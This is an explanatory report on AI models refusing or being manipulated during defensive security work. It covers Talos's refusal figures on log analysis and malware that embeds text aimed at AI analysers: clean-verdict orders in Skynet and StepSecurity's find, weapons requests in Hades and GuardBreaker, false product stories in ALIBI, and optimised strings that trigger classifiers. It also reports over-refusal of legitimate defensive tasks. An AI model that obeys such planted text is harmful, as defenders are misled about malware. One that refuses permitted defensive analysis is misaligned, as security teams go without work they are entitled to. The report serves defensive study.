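Cisco Talos' *Choose your fighter* provides the most systematic recent figures. Talos tested 66 configurations of Anthropic and OpenAI models, each pairing a model with a setting for how much it reasons before answering. The models received 88 files of security logs, containing 80,054 records from network sensors, firewalls, individual computers and web services. They had to use ordinary command-line tools to judge whether the logs were real or synthetic.

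Talos generated the logs itself and told the models that the logs might be real. Talos chose this task because it requires much the same work as investigating an incident, but its scores are easy to compare. Nobody asked the models to write an exploit or break into anything.

In each of five rounds, four instances of the model examined the logs, for a total of 20 planned evaluations per configuration. Each instance had instructions for a different security role, such as threat hunter or network analyst. A round counted only if all four instances delivered a valid report. Talos allowed a limited number of retries and treated a classifier's block the same as the model's own refusal, since neither produces an analysis.

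Claude Sonnet 5 had no refusals at the low and medium reasoning settings, one at high, four at the next level and five at the maximum, though these numbers are small. The increase may be because a model that reasons longer reads more of the logs and writes more about them, which produces more text that could trigger a classifier. Talos did not test this explanation. It did find that more reasoning often failed to improve the analysis, so a team that chooses the highest setting may get more refusals without better answers.

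Formatting errors, like refusals, can leave a defender without a result. At the maximum setting, Claude Sonnet 4.6 returned its report in an invalid format in 15 of 29 attempts, which is higher than any refusal count for Sonnet 5. A defender who counts only missing verdicts would not be able to tell formatting errors from refusals.

The ten best configurations were all versions of GPT-5.6, and nine of them completed all five rounds. This suggests that OpenAI's safeguards rarely prevented the work, although the retries could have hidden an occasional refusal. In the DeepLearning.AI letter, by contrast, GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models that refused. This may be because reviewing code for vulnerabilities looks more like preparing an attack than checking whether a log is genuine does.

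Fable is missing from the 66 configurations because Talos could not get enough answers from it, even though the task was purely defensive. In early tests, safeguards blocked 21 of 31 attempts (68%), including all eight at the maximum setting. This rate is inflated because it includes retries of evaluations the safeguards had already blocked. Of the 20 evaluations Talos planned, 10 never produced a result, and no reasoning setting produced a complete set of four reports.

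Talos ran these tests from an account in Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which loosens safeguards for recognised security professionals, and says the refusals occurred "even with relaxed guardrails". But PromptArmor reports that the programme covers Opus and Sonnet models, not Fable 5. If that was still true when Talos ran its tests, Fable's safeguards were at full strength, and the result is not evidence of how well the relaxed ones work.

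The results also differ greatly from those of the student competition, where log analysis was the only task with no refusals. The models are two years apart, but the requests probably differed too. Campbell and colleagues identified log analysis by words such as the names of search tools, so many of those prompts may have been short questions about how to search a log. Talos and Hugging Face gave the models the logs themselves. Such logs record the commands an intruder ran and the files they left behind, so the intruder writes part of what the model reads. The more a safeguard reacts to this evidence instead of the defender's question, the more influence the intruder has over whether the defender gets an answer.

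### What benchmarks measure

A benchmark could in principle replace these scattered figures with a comparable rate for every model. Many safety benchmarks can't, because they test only whether a model complies with harmful requests. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on them because, as Campbell and colleagues point out, they count every refusal as a success. Campbell and colleagues cite HarmBench as an example.

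At least three benchmarks count mistaken refusals. OR-Bench, from 2024, tests only for over-refusal. CyberSecEval 2 calculates a false refusal rate for cybersecurity, using artificial challenges. FORTRESS, from 2025, measures both over-refusal and resistance to jailbreaks. Measuring both is useful because developers can easily improve one at the expense of the other. For example, a model that answers everything has no false refusals but also no resistance to jailbreaks.

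None of these designs closely reproduces what happened at Hugging Face. Hugging Face's requests failed because of the attack material inside them, but a benchmark of short questions tests how a model reacts to a defender's wording. A closer test would give an agent a long log from a real intrusion, let it work as long as it needed, and record whether it delivered a usable report. Talos's experiment is the closest to this, though it used synthetic logs and was meant to help security teams choose a model.

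Campbell and colleagues propose that developers also measure how refusals affect the outcome of the defender's task, and whether a model responds sensibly to evidence of authorisation. The first measure would separate refusals that delay a defender by a few seconds from those that prevent the defender from finishing the task.

Published refusal rates also go out of date quickly. The newest models in these tests, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, appeared in June and July 2026, and a provider can adjust a classifier without releasing a new model. Cisco Talos therefore advises security teams to measure how often their own models refuse. To spot refusals caused by an attacker, a team would need that rate for each kind of task. If a model blocks half of all forensic logs, another blocked log is unremarkable, but a refusal on a routine package that it normally reads deserves a closer look.

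## Malware that carries text meant to trigger a refusal

The intruder at Hugging Face caused refusals by accident, but some malware authors write text specifically for the defender's model. In 2025 they wanted the model to report that a file was harmless. By June 2026 some were planting text that seemed designed to stop it from reporting anything.

### Files that claim to be harmless

Fetterman starts the history of the practice with FRUITSHELL, the script that poses as a prime number generator. Its author wrote it for PowerShell, the command language built into Windows, and split the attacker's connection code across variables named after fruit, presumably to keep it from looking like a known attack tool. The opening comment also discourages AI tools from analysing the file. A public copy has January 2025 in its file name, and Google's threat researchers have reported attackers using the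 script.

In June 2025 an anonymous user in the Netherlands uploaded a different kind of sample to VirusTotal, a service that checks suspicious files with many antivirus products. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes this program, which its author named Skynet. It contains a message instructing any AI that reads it to drop its instructions and answer that it has found no malware. Compilers discard comments, so the author stored the message as text in the compiled program's data. Check Point's researchers gave the code to two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, and both ignored the message and continued the analysis.

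Skynet's author may not have been serious. The malware checks whether it is running on a virtual machine, the kind of disposable computer analysts use to open suspicious files, and sets up a connection through the anonymity network Tor. But it prints the private keys it finds to its own output instead of sending them to anyone. The researchers thought it was a test version or an isolated component, and only speculated about why it contained the message. Hendrik de Bruin, a consultant at Check Point, told The Stack that the malware was "definitely not at a nation-state level of sophistication".

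Check Point's *AI Evasion* calls Skynet the first documented case of malware that uses prompt injection to evade AI detection, while Fetterman considers FRUITSHELL the first. Both can be right, because a script may circulate for months before anyone describes it publicly.

Check Point Research expected more and better attempts, based on what had happened with sandboxes, the isolated environments in which defenders run suspicious files to watch what they do. Once sandboxes became common, malware authors developed hundreds of ways to detect or escape them. The researchers also thought that a message like Skynet's would have to be written with far more skill to succeed.

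### The Hades packages

The aim changed in June 2026, with a wave of malicious Python packages called Hades. Hades belongs to the same broad campaign as Shai-Hulud, the worm in which Cohen found text resembling a forbidden request. The Hacker News (2026) reported 37 malicious *wheels* (archives used to install Python packages) across 19 packages on PyPI, the public registry of Python software. SecurityWeek dates the next batch to June 8.

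Kirill Boychenko, a researcher at the security company Socket, describes that batch in *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers*. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard for connecting AI models to other software.) The batch added 23 malicious package versions, bringing Socket's count for the whole campaign, including the npm packages, to 471.

Some of the packages were malicious versions of real research software, such as software for recording patients' symptoms in a standard form. Others had names that a programmer might type by mistake, or that sounded like popular AI tools.

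In the earlier batch, a small startup file made Python download Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, and use it to run _index.js. In the bioinformatics packages of June 8, the attackers moved the launching code into a compiled extension, which runs as soon as a programmer imports the package. Endor Labs found that the readable Python code in one of these packages was legitimate and unmodified, so anyone reviewing only that code would have found nothing wrong.

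The credential stealer in the JavaScript file collects passwords and access tokens for code repositories, package registries and cloud services, and also the configuration of AI programming tools. A stolen publishing token lets the attackers release more infected packages under a real developer's name.

The stealer follows a long comment that contains false system instructions and requests for help with biological and nuclear weapons. Bun skips this text, so the comment doesn't affect the theft.

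In a reply to Schneier's blog post about this malware, reader Clive Robinson explained why a language model doesn't skip comments in the code. The interpreter, the program that runs the code, discards them early on, but the model has no rule for doing this. Guardrails on the model's input have to discard them instead.

The file's layout also favours the attackers. Endor Labs found that the comment fills lines 1 to 99 and the whole executable program is on line 101, so a scanner that sent a model only the first hundred lines would send no working code. The file is 5,378,775 bytes long, or over 1.3 million tokens at roughly four bytes per token. Many models cannot accept that much in one request, so a scanner may well have to cut the file, and the comment will remain if the scanner keeps the beginning.

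Socket believes that the attackers designed the comment to trigger refusals. It also lists other possible effects, including confusing the model, filling its input with irrelevant material and leading it to classify the file too early. The false system instructions make these effects plausible. Hades is therefore good evidence that the attackers tried to disrupt AI analysis, but slightly weaker evidence that they wanted a refusal in particular. SC Media, which reports Socket's findings, says only that the text was "likely" an attempt to cause one.

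The comment threatens systems that use a language model as the first check and give it the start of a file without marking the text as untrusted. Socket says the comment is no "magical bypass", since searches for known byte patterns still work, and so do tools that unscramble the code or monitor what it does when it runs.

Socket's report also includes an analysis by the company's own AI scanner, which correctly described how one of the malicious packages, langchain-core-mcp, worked. Unlike the others, this package contained only a loader that searched the computer for _index.js, without the file itself. The scanner therefore did not process the comment meant to trigger a refusal, and its success does not show how it would have responded to that comment.

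### GuardBreaker

Two months later, a similar comment turned up in an attack on a specific target in Ukraine. *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* (Markovic, 2026) reported on August 31 that ESET had found the comment in a script that UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, used early in the attack. ESET named the technique GuardBreaker.

The script is in VBScript, an old Windows scripting language. It downloads and installs MATCHBOIL, a *loader*, which is a program that brings in further malware. According to ESET, only UAC-0099 uses MATCHBOIL, so the loader is stronger evidence than the comment that the script is linked to the group.

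The comment contains a decoy request for guidance on building a nuclear weapon. ESET says the group wanted an AI code scanner to stop at the request, before it reached the malicious code. This is a clearer case than Hades because ESET describes no false system instructions alongside the request. Such a request has little obvious use in malware except to make a model refuse.

ESET also takes the comment as a sign that UAC-0099 considered that the target's defences might include an AI system. It notes that in other recent attacks the group's malware checked for running copies of IDA, which disassembles compiled programs, and Wireshark, which records network traffic.

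That comparison supports a second explanation equally well. IDA is a tool for malware analysts, and few espionage targets would have it installed. The group may have expected a security company to obtain the script later and examine it with AI. The comment would then be meant to delay discovery of the campaign, and a refusal could help the attackers even if the target had no defending model.

Fourteen months after someone uploaded Skynet, which De Bruin had judged too crude for a state's hackers, a Russia-aligned group was using an even simpler message. GuardBreaker suggests that attackers with more resources don't necessarily write more sophisticated messages, although Check Point Research had predicted that these attempts would grow in both number and sophistication.

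### Messages with other aims

Other malware from the same period carries messages for AI analysts that aren't meant to trigger a refusal. *This macOS malware can avoid AI analysis with gaslighting prompts* (Fadilpašić, 2026), published on June 26, describes Gaslight, macOS malware that steals information. Its hidden prompts are meant to trick AI-assisted analysis into showing errors. Like a refusal, an error can leave a defender without a verdict, but it doesn't depend on the model's safety training.

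ESET mentions two further cases. In the campaign that included Hades, the security company StepSecurity found a prompt instructing any model that read the file to ignore the malicious code and report the package as clean. In a separate incident, an npm package repeated one short phrase tens of thousands of times before the malicious script, apparently to use up the model's *context window*, the amount of text it can take in at once.

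| Case | Content of the message | Apparent aim |
|---|---|---|
| FRUITSHELL | Claim that the script is harmless | Clean verdict, or no analysis |
| Skynet | Order to report no malware | Clean verdict |
| Hades packages | False instructions and weapons requests | Refusal, possibly also confusion |
| StepSecurity's find | Order to report the package as clean | Clean verdict |
| Gaslight | Prompts hidden in the program | Errors in the analysis |
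| npm package with a repeated phrase | Filler text | Exhausted context window |
| GuardBreaker | Request about a nuclear weapon | Refusal |

In this list, only Hades, GuardBreaker and the Shai-Hulud sample that Cohen examined appear meant to trigger a refusal. Frichette reports that malware has used Anthropic's test string, which would be another case, but describes no sample.

Attackers now try to trigger refusals, but they haven't stopped asking for a clean verdict. They asked for one in the StepSecurity prompt, which was part of the same campaign as the weapons text. They may have been trying several messages to see which worked, or different people may have written them. Researchers have linked the packages through their code and methods, but that doesn't prove that one person wrote every message.

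A different development, from October 2026, concerns *skills*, packages of instructions that teach an AI agent a particular task. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) followed an analysis of 35,878 skills. These malicious skills hide text from the reviewer, whereas Hades and GuardBreaker relied on the reviewing model reading theirs.

### Reuse and what Talos counted

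The FRUITSHELL comment is the best evidence that malware authors borrow these messages from one another. Fetterman found it in nine other scripts, none of which is a version of FRUITSHELL. Their authors had copied it into unrelated malware, which ranged from simple scripts to an advanced collection that Talos calls ROZESHELL.

Several authors are unlikely to have invented the same false description independently, so the copying is well established. But the copying is weak evidence that the comment works, because an author can paste it in without testing it. The low success rates in Fetterman's own tests suggest that many copies have no effect.

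The evidence of copying is thinner for weapons text. Cohen's sample and the Hades packages come from the same campaign, so they may resemble each other only because the attackers reused their own work. UAC-0099 could have taken the idea from the reports on Hades, which were public more than two months before Markovic's article. The group could also have thought of it independently, since most chatbot users know that a chatbot won't help them build a nuclear weapon. ESET does not say where the group got the idea.

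The four families in Talos's wider collection of 84 samples are FRUITSHELL, PLOTSAFE, HOLLOWCLAD and MANTLEMAZE. *Introducing CAIRN* (Fetterman, 2026) describes the tool behind the collection. CAIRN searches existing records about a file, such as its readable text, its behaviour in a sandbox and the labels antivirus products have given it, so it doesn't need to download or run the file. Up to 24 filters select candidates, one of which looks for text explicitly addressed to AI analysis systems.

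Pattern-matching rules then sort the candidates into three tiers. The lowest tier requires only a trace of AI, such as the web address of a model provider. The middle tier requires a combination of traces that suggests either what the malware uses AI for or that it tries to evade AI analysis. In the highest tier, CAIRN assigns a sample to a named family, which requires a match with features that researchers have already confirmed for that family.

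This method suits FRUITSHELL, whose comment names its intended readers. It may suit GuardBreaker less well. A request for help with a weapon doesn't have to mention malware analysis or address an AI analyst, so a search for text addressed to one could miss it. Talos also defines the category as malware with natural-language instructions meant to influence automated analysis, and that definition covers requests for a clean verdict. The count of 84 samples therefore probably includes many messages with other aims and may leave out some refusal triggers.

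The figure is also not a count of attacks, because one actor can produce dozens of slightly different files, and a sample on VirusTotal may never have reached a victim. The collection ends in July, before ESET's discovery became public.

### No product publicly shown to have failed

Attackers have put refusal triggers into working malware, as Hades and GuardBreaker show. Hades reached a public registry from which developers install software, and UAC-0099 used GuardBreaker against a real target. Both cases go well beyond Skynet, which may have been an experiment.

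Neither Socket nor ESET identifies a security product that let the malware through because its model refused. *Russian Malware Is Trying to Attack Your AI Security Analyst* (BugsToday, 2026) says of GuardBreaker that public reporting names no model or product the technique has defeated. BugsToday is a small, anonymous security blog and a weak source on its own, but nothing in ESET's account contradicts it.

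Cohen got refusals when he gave the Shai-Hulud sample to several models, so the text can stop a model's analysis. His tests don't show that a company's scanner stopped in the same way and that the company then installed the package. Installation would also depend on the scanner's other checks and on how it handled the refusal.

The lack of a known victim is only weak evidence that the method fails in practice. A company that installed malware after its scanner refused to read it might never find out why, because a refusal can look like a successful response in its logs. If it did find out, it would have little reason to disclose it, and the scanner's vendor would have even less.

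The published cases are also a biased sample, because researchers can describe only malware that someone has examined and caught. An attack would be missing from the sample if the trigger worked and no other check caught the malware.

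## Tests of which disguises cause a refusal

Few researchers have tested whether planted text makes a defending model refuse, and their results conflict. In April 2026, one reported that text about weapons had no effect on Claude, but that code resembling malware made it refuse in every repeated run. In June 2026, another found that text about weapons stopped Claude in every setup he tried.

### Inert text and task disguise

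The weapons requests in Hades and GuardBreaker are *inert text*, meaning prohibited-looking material placed beside the malware but unrelated to it. A defender could delete it without losing anything.

A *task disguise* makes the analysis resemble a prohibited request. For example, an attacker might add functions that openly collect passwords and write ransom notes, so that a request to explain the file looks like a request for help with malware. The attack log at Hugging Face had a similar effect, though nobody intended it. A defender can't just delete such material, because it may be the part that needs explaining.

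Inert text is more convenient for the attacker than readable malicious functions. The same passage can go in any file, whereas older scanners may recognise the functions, which is why malware authors usually obfuscate their code.

ESET also mentions that an attacker could disguise malicious code as confidential or sensitive data. The text in Cohen's sample imitates classified documents about weapon systems, so it already combines secrecy with weapons. GuardBreaker's comment is a plain request for help. ESET describes what the comment was for but reports no test of it.

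### One malware sample in several services

Cohen gave the same Shai-Hulud file to a range of models in the ways people normally use them: through chatbots, APIs, Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code, and Ollama, which runs open-weight models on the user's own computer.

Claude's guardrail blocked the analysis in every mode. Gemini's guardrail blocked it through the API, but the Gemini chatbot identified the malware. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local copy of Qwen read the file to the end and pointed out the obfuscated code and the planted text.

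Cohen concludes that the outcome depended on whether a guardrail screened the analysis, not on which model was smarter. The local Qwen result supports the claim that intelligence was not decisive, since the model had no hosted safety layer, its own training did not make it refuse, and it was capable enough to recognise the malware. It is less certain that the presence of a guardrail decided the outcome. OpenAI says it uses classifiers in its public products, so ChatGPT probably had a guardrail too, and that guardrail let the analysis through. The outcome may therefore depend more on what a guardrail reacts to than on whether there is one.

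Cohen saw that the blocked models had often begun a correct analysis before a refusal replaced it. A language model can't erase words it has already sent, so other software must have made the replacement. This is good evidence that a safety classifier caused these refusals, and that the planted text therefore did not have to stop the model from reading the code.

A person watching a chat window might read the findings before they disappear, but an automated scanner probably would not use them, especially if its developer follows Anthropic's advice to discard partial answers.

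Cohen does not describe giving the models the same malware without the weapons text. That text may not have caused the blocks, because Anthropic's classifiers also look for cyber harm, and an explanation of a credential-stealing worm might have triggered them by itself. The timing of the blocks doesn't show which was responsible, because by then the answers had mentioned both the malicious code and the planted text. Anthropic can attach a policy category to a refusal, which could help identify the cause, but Cohen doesn't report one.

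He also doesn't give the model versions or say how many times he ran each one. He warns that the results reflect particular configurations and will change as companies adjust their guardrails. The test therefore shows that some widely used services refused to analyse a real malware file, but it doesn't establish a refusal rate or prove that the weapons text caused every block.

### Harmless code and malware-like functions

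Guzmán Lorenzo (2026) found the opposite in *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, after testing Claude Opus 4.6 between March 22 and April 5. Guzmán Lorenzo runs a website and wanted to make its JavaScript harder to reconstruct with AI. The planted text was therefore meant to protect legitimate code, but it should affect the model in much the same way as text planted by a malware author.

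Most of the tests used a short program that arranges a network of points on a screen by simulating forces between them. Guzmán Lorenzo added various kinds of misleading or alarming content to the program and asked Claude to analyse it. The first round used Claude Code, with one run for each version. The second used the API without tools, with three to six runs for each condition and 192 runs in all. Nine of those used a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5.

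| Content and request | Interface | Refusals by Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons text in readable, harmless code | Claude Code | 0 of 1 |
| Readable malware-like functions | Claude Code | Partial, 1 run |
| Readable malware-like functions | API | 3 of 3 |
| The same functions, obfuscated | Claude Code | 0 of 1 |
| Malware-like functions and misleading names, obfuscated | Claude Code | 0 of 1 |
| Malware-like functions and misleading names, obfuscated | API | 5 of 5 |
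| Harmless code with misleading names | API | 0 of 5 |
| The same harmless code, practical framing | API | 1 of 5 |
| The same harmless code, security framing | API | 5 of 5 |

Weapons text, false comments and legal threats did not stop the analysis. In all seven tests of inert content, Claude identified the content as dead code (code that never does anything) or prompt injection. Only one of those tests used weapons text by itself.

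The malware-like functions built ransom notes, lists of exploits and collections of credentials. Haiku also refused them in all three runs. The functions' behavior mattered more than their names. When a function had a name suggesting credential theft but only calculated a distance, Claude treated it as "physics with edgy names". This fits Campbell and colleagues' finding that attack vocabulary explains few refusals.

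Guzmán Lorenzo also changed how the request described the task. Claude refused to work on the harmless program in all five runs with a security framing and in one of five with a practical framing. If the framing made no difference, the chance of six refusals splitting at least this unevenly, in either direction, would be about 5%. This is reasonable evidence of an effect on this program, but the paper does not include the two prompts, so it is hard to know which words mattered.

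An attacker doesn't normally write the defender's prompt. But a malware scanner's prompt nearly always contains a security question, so the scanner's developer may be making refusals more likely even without an attack.

### How much a few runs can show

The samples are tiny. If a model refuses with probability p on each run, the chance of n refusals in n independent runs is pⁿ. The lowest refusal rate that would still produce such a result at least 5% of the time is therefore:

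p = 0.05^(1/n)

For three refusals in three runs this gives 37%, and for five in five it gives 55%. The malware-like functions clearly can cause refusals, but the true rate could be much lower than the "100%" in the paper's results. The single run with weapons text is even weaker evidence, because if that text caused a refusal half the time, one run would have a 50% chance of missing the effect.

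Another problem is that the API tests counted refusals with a program that looked for words and phrases such as "malware", "I won't", "do not run" and "compromised". An answer warning that a file is malware and that nobody should run it could count as a refusal. Such an answer fails a user who wanted the code reconstructed, but it is the right verdict when a scanner only has to decide whether to block the file.

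Guzmán Lorenzo checked ten responses by hand, including some with malware-like functions and some with the security framing, and agreed with the program on all ten. The refusals are therefore less likely to be just an artefact of the word list. But a scanner's operator cannot learn from this check how many of the refusals also contained a usable warning.

When Guzmán Lorenzo gave Claude Code a partly obfuscated file containing realistic malware functions, it classified the whole file as malware and refused to read further. That classification would be enough for a package scanner, but not for an investigator trying to find out which credentials the malware stole.

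### The reversal on obfuscated code

Obfuscation seemed to reverse the refusal in one test. After Guzmán Lorenzo obfuscated the file containing the malware-like functions, Claude Code went into what the paper calls "forensics mode" and completely reconstructed the malicious code. One explanation is that obfuscation made the malware look like evidence to examine instead of something the user wanted to develop.

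This was a single run, and the results for another file in the study suggest a different explanation. That file was obfuscated and combined malware-like functions with misleading names. Claude Code analysed it without refusing, but the API refused it in all five runs. If obfuscation reliably prevented refusals, the API should have analysed it too.

The interface may therefore have mattered more than the obfuscation. Claude Code could use tools and work through a file in steps, whereas each API run was a single exchange. In some Claude Code sessions, Guzmán Lorenzo also asked follow-up questions to see whether Claude would keep refusing. On one version of the website's own code, Claude first refused, then complied when pressed. An automated scanner that sends one request and records the answer would have recorded only the refusal.

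### Why the results for Claude conflict

Weapons text appeared to stop Claude in Cohen's test but not in Guzmán Lorenzo's. Both researchers used Claude Code, so the interface can't fully explain the difference. The model may have been different. Guzmán Lorenzo tested Opus 4.6 in March and April, while Cohen published in June and names no version. Anthropic may also have adjusted its classifiers between the two tests.

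The files were also very different. Cohen's weapons text was above a real worm. Guzmán Lorenzo tested weapons text by itself only in a harmless program, which contained no malicious code for a classifier to detect. The text and the worm together may cause a refusal when the text alone does not, or the worm may have caused the refusal without the text. The weapons passages differed too, and one may have imitated prohibited material more convincingly than the other.

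Testing four versions of a file would separate these effects: the malware with and without the weapons text, and a harmless program with and without it. A researcher would have to run each version many times on the same model within a short period, and record whether a classifier or the model itself refused. Cohen's published results cover the malware with the weapons text, and Guzmán Lorenzo's single run covers the harmless program with it.

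The request also has to stay the same, because rewording it was enough to raise refusals of Guzmán Lorenzo's harmless program from one in five to five in five. Cisco Talos compared 66 model configurations on security logs and likewise found that prompts and the analyst role given to a model drastically change the outcome. A result from a general request to explain a file may not apply to a scanner that gives the model the role of malware analyst.

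### What counted as success in Talos's tests

Fetterman's figure of about 35% for the best evasion techniques measures how often they steer the AI's verdict in the attacker's favor, not how often they cause a refusal. Fetterman writes only that they "steered the outcome" in the attacker's favor, but *Making sure the checks get printed*, a newsletter his colleague Cadieux (2026) published the same day, refers specifically to the AI's verdict.

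Success therefore meant a verdict more favorable to the attacker. Neither description defines success as a refusal or makes clear how Talos would classify a run with no verdict. That classification can greatly change the success rate. Suppose that in 100 runs on malware, a model gives 10 clean verdicts, refuses 25 times and correctly reports malware 65 times. The attack succeeds in 10% of runs if only a clean verdict counts, and in 35% if anything other than a malware report counts.

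Another difference is that Fetterman's 35% refers only to the best techniques, while Cadieux applies it to "these prompt-injection techniques" without that restriction. Fetterman's wording is safer to use, and it implies that other techniques did worse.

Choosing the best-performing techniques can also exaggerate how well they work. If a researcher tests ten techniques 20 times each, and each technique succeeds 25% of the time in the long run, the highest score will typically be about 40% by chance. Cadieux does not give the number of runs, so the size of this effect in Talos's figure is unclear.

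Cadieux says the techniques range from simple comments telling an AI to ignore a file to "template spraying", which is meant to trick particular language models. Text written for one model may not affect another, so the 35% would also depend on which models Talos included. The figure is still evidence that embedded instructions sometimes work.

### False stories that seek a wrong verdict

Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *ALIBI*, tested an attack clearly meant to produce a wrong verdict. They added a section of text, which never runs, to compiled malware. The text presents the program as part of a genuine security product and explains its suspicious abilities, such as capturing the screen or monitoring the clipboard, as expected features of such a product.

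The researchers started with 50 malicious Windows programs. A conventional tool extracted information from each one, such as its readable text and the system functions it used, and a language model then rated the program benign, suspicious, malicious or unknown. Before the attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro rated 35 of the 50 malicious. The researchers used those 35 to compare three models, with one request per file. The rates and average changes in severity that they report imply these verdicts after the attack:

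| Model | Benign | Unknown | Suspicious | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 0 | 3 | 22 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 20 |

Choi and colleagues calculate two success rates. The strict rate counts only benign verdicts, and the soft rate counts every verdict except malicious. For GPT-5.5 Pro's 35 answers, the strict rate is 0% and the soft rate is 71%.

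The soft rates for GPT and Claude somewhat overstate the attack's effect, because the researchers used Gemini's original verdicts as the baseline for all three models. Their separate analysis of the models' confidence shows that, of the 25 files that received milder verdicts from GPT, it rated nine suspicious both before and after the attack. The false story can therefore have caused at most 16 of the 25 milder verdicts. For Claude, the maximum is 14 of 15.

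An "unknown" verdict is the closest thing in this study to a refusal, because the model does not classify the file. Choi and colleagues rank it between benign and suspicious because it leads to no immediate action by an analyst. By that ranking, an "unknown" verdict is better for an attacker than a "suspicious" one. The ranking assumes that nobody has set up the scanner to treat "unknown" as a warning.

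Claude gave a definite verdict on all 35 malicious programs, in contrast to its refusals in the other two tests. The different requests may explain much of this contrast. Choi and colleagues asked Claude to classify the programs from extracted information, while Guzmán Lorenzo asked it to reconstruct the code itself. Claude's version and safeguards also differed between the studies. Still, the result shows that evidence from real malware doesn't always cause a refusal, even when someone has added text to manipulate the model.

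When the researchers planted text that simply told Gemini to change its verdict, it labeled none of the 35 malware files benign, whereas the false story worked on 86% of them. This gap is another reason not to treat Talos's 35% as typical of all planted text.

The story also works better when it suits the program. In an earlier comparison on Gemini, a vague claim that the file was an academic sample changed 40% of the verdicts to benign. The figure rose to 51% when the file was presented as an authorised security test, and to 83% when it was presented as a security product checking itself. The researchers then adapted the story for 40 malicious Linux programs, many of which resembled software for taking over internet-connected devices. The story explained these programs' behaviour less well, and Gemini rated 16 of them benign.

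A poor story can help the defender. In small pilot tests, contradictory details led models to conclude that a program was pretending to be something else. Claude often treated the self-justifying text as suspicious in itself, because legitimate products rarely contain explanations addressed to someone taking them apart. Inert weapons text doesn't have to explain anything about the file, so it needs no tailoring. But it can also reveal the attack, as it did when ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen pointed out the text to Cohen.

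A warning in the prompt reduced the effect of the false stories but did not eliminate it. Choi and colleagues told Gemini that an attacker controls the text and other details inside a file, and told it to verify any claims found there. Benign verdicts fell from 29 to 15 out of 35. The researchers had not tailored the warning to their attack, so it may also help against other false stories.

Guzmán Lorenzo had Claude reconstruct the code of a harmless program with misleading names, such as "attraction" for a force that pushes points apart. Claude kept at least some of the wrong names in every ordinary run, even though its comments usually described the force correctly. Telling it to check the names or warning it that they might be adversarial failed in all nine runs that included these prompts. When asked for a fresh implementation, Claude kept "attraction" in only one of five runs.

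Both attacks depend on the main model accepting something false, so changing its instructions can at least sometimes help. Changing them would do little when a separate classifier blocks the answer, as in Cohen's test.

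## Triggers found by optimisation and planted in documents or training data

The triggers in known malware look handwritten. Researchers have also searched for triggers with programs that repeatedly alter a piece of text and keep the versions that cause the most refusals. They have tested these triggers mainly on chatbots and question-answering systems, not on malware scanners. But their experiments cover far more requests than the malware tests, and the researchers usually check that the system answers normally without the trigger.

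### Making a safeguard block a safe request

Zhang and colleagues treat a safeguard as a function f that reads a request and returns 1 if it finds unsafe content and 0 if it doesn't. The request consists of the user's own text u and a template t, the fixed wording that an application puts around it. An attacker may change the template into g(t), change the safeguard into f′, or do both. The attack succeeds completely if, for every safe text u in a test set,

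f(u ⊕ t) = 0 and f′(u ⊕ g(t)) = 1

where ⊕ joins two pieces of text. In words, the safeguard passes the original request and blocks the altered one. The first condition is needed to show that the attacker caused the refusal. Cohen's test of the Shai-Hulud sample had no such check.

The paper considers four kinds of attacker:

- A *white-box* attacker knows the safeguard's parameters, as anyone can with an open-weight classifier, and adds text to the template.
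- A *black-box* attacker also adds text, but can only send requests and read the responses.
- An attacker who poisons the fine-tuning slips bad examples into the data for a model's additional training and leaves the template alone.
- An attacker with a *backdoor* trains the model to refuse whenever a certain sentence appears, then adds that sentence to the template.

All four want the attack to be effective, meaning that the safeguard blocks as many safe requests as possible, and stealthy, meaning that a person reading the template doesn't notice the added text. The researchers measure stealth by the length of the text and by how little its meaning resembles known harmful content.

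Their search starts from an openly harmful request, which already makes the safeguard block most safe requests. It then looks for versions that work about as well but are shorter and less obviously harmful, so it mainly adds stealth. On Llama Guard 3, an earlier search method that ignored stealth produced strings averaging 179 characters, while the new method's strings averaged 40. Hades and GuardBreaker did not use this step, and their weapons requests are in plain view.

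### Short strings against safety classifiers

Strings of about 30 characters, made only of English words, caused Llama Guard 3 to block 97.4% of safe requests. The requests included general questions, programming and maths problems, logic puzzles and reading exercises, and each string had to work on all of them. The table shows how the results changed with the string's position when the search could also use special characters.

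| Safeguard and type of attack | String at the end | String at the start | Random position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, white-box | 96.3% | 68.0% | 53.5% |
| Llama Guard 3, white-box | 98.8% | 94.4% | 83.5% |
| Llama Guard 3, black-box | 85.1% | 86.6% | 51.3% |
| GPT-3.5, black-box | 52.7% | 28.7% | 15.5% |
| GPT-4o, black-box | 15.5% | 12.7% | 12.0% |

The newer Llama Guard was easier to attack than the original. Across the six white-box settings in which a string had to work on every kind of task, the average success rate was 72% against the original and 92% against the newer version. Meta may have made the classifier better at catching harmful requests without testing whether an attacker could trigger it deliberately.

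The strings worked best on short requests. General questions, which mostly had fewer than 300 characters, were easier to block than programming and logic problems, which often had more than 1,000. The longest requests had about 3,000 characters, whereas the Hades file has more than five million. A 30-character string would probably have less influence in a file that large, but someone who writes the whole file can use more than 30 characters.

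Strings optimised on Llama Guard 3 transferred unevenly to other models. They blocked 65.8% of requests on Llama Guard 2 and 54.8% on Vicuna, an open-weight chatbot, but only 27.8% on the first Llama Guard and 0.7% on GPT-4o. An attacker therefore can't count on a string optimised on a public classifier to work on a private one. A defender who screens files with a public classifier is more exposed, because the attacker can download it and search for a string that works on it.

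Zhang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o resists the attack because it reasons before answering. This is doubtful, since GPT-4o normally answers straight away. It differs from GPT-3.5 in many other ways, and the experiments don't isolate the cause of its resistance.

An optimised string has much the same effect as Anthropic's old test string, but a developer can't simply disable it, because an attacker can run the search again and get a new one.

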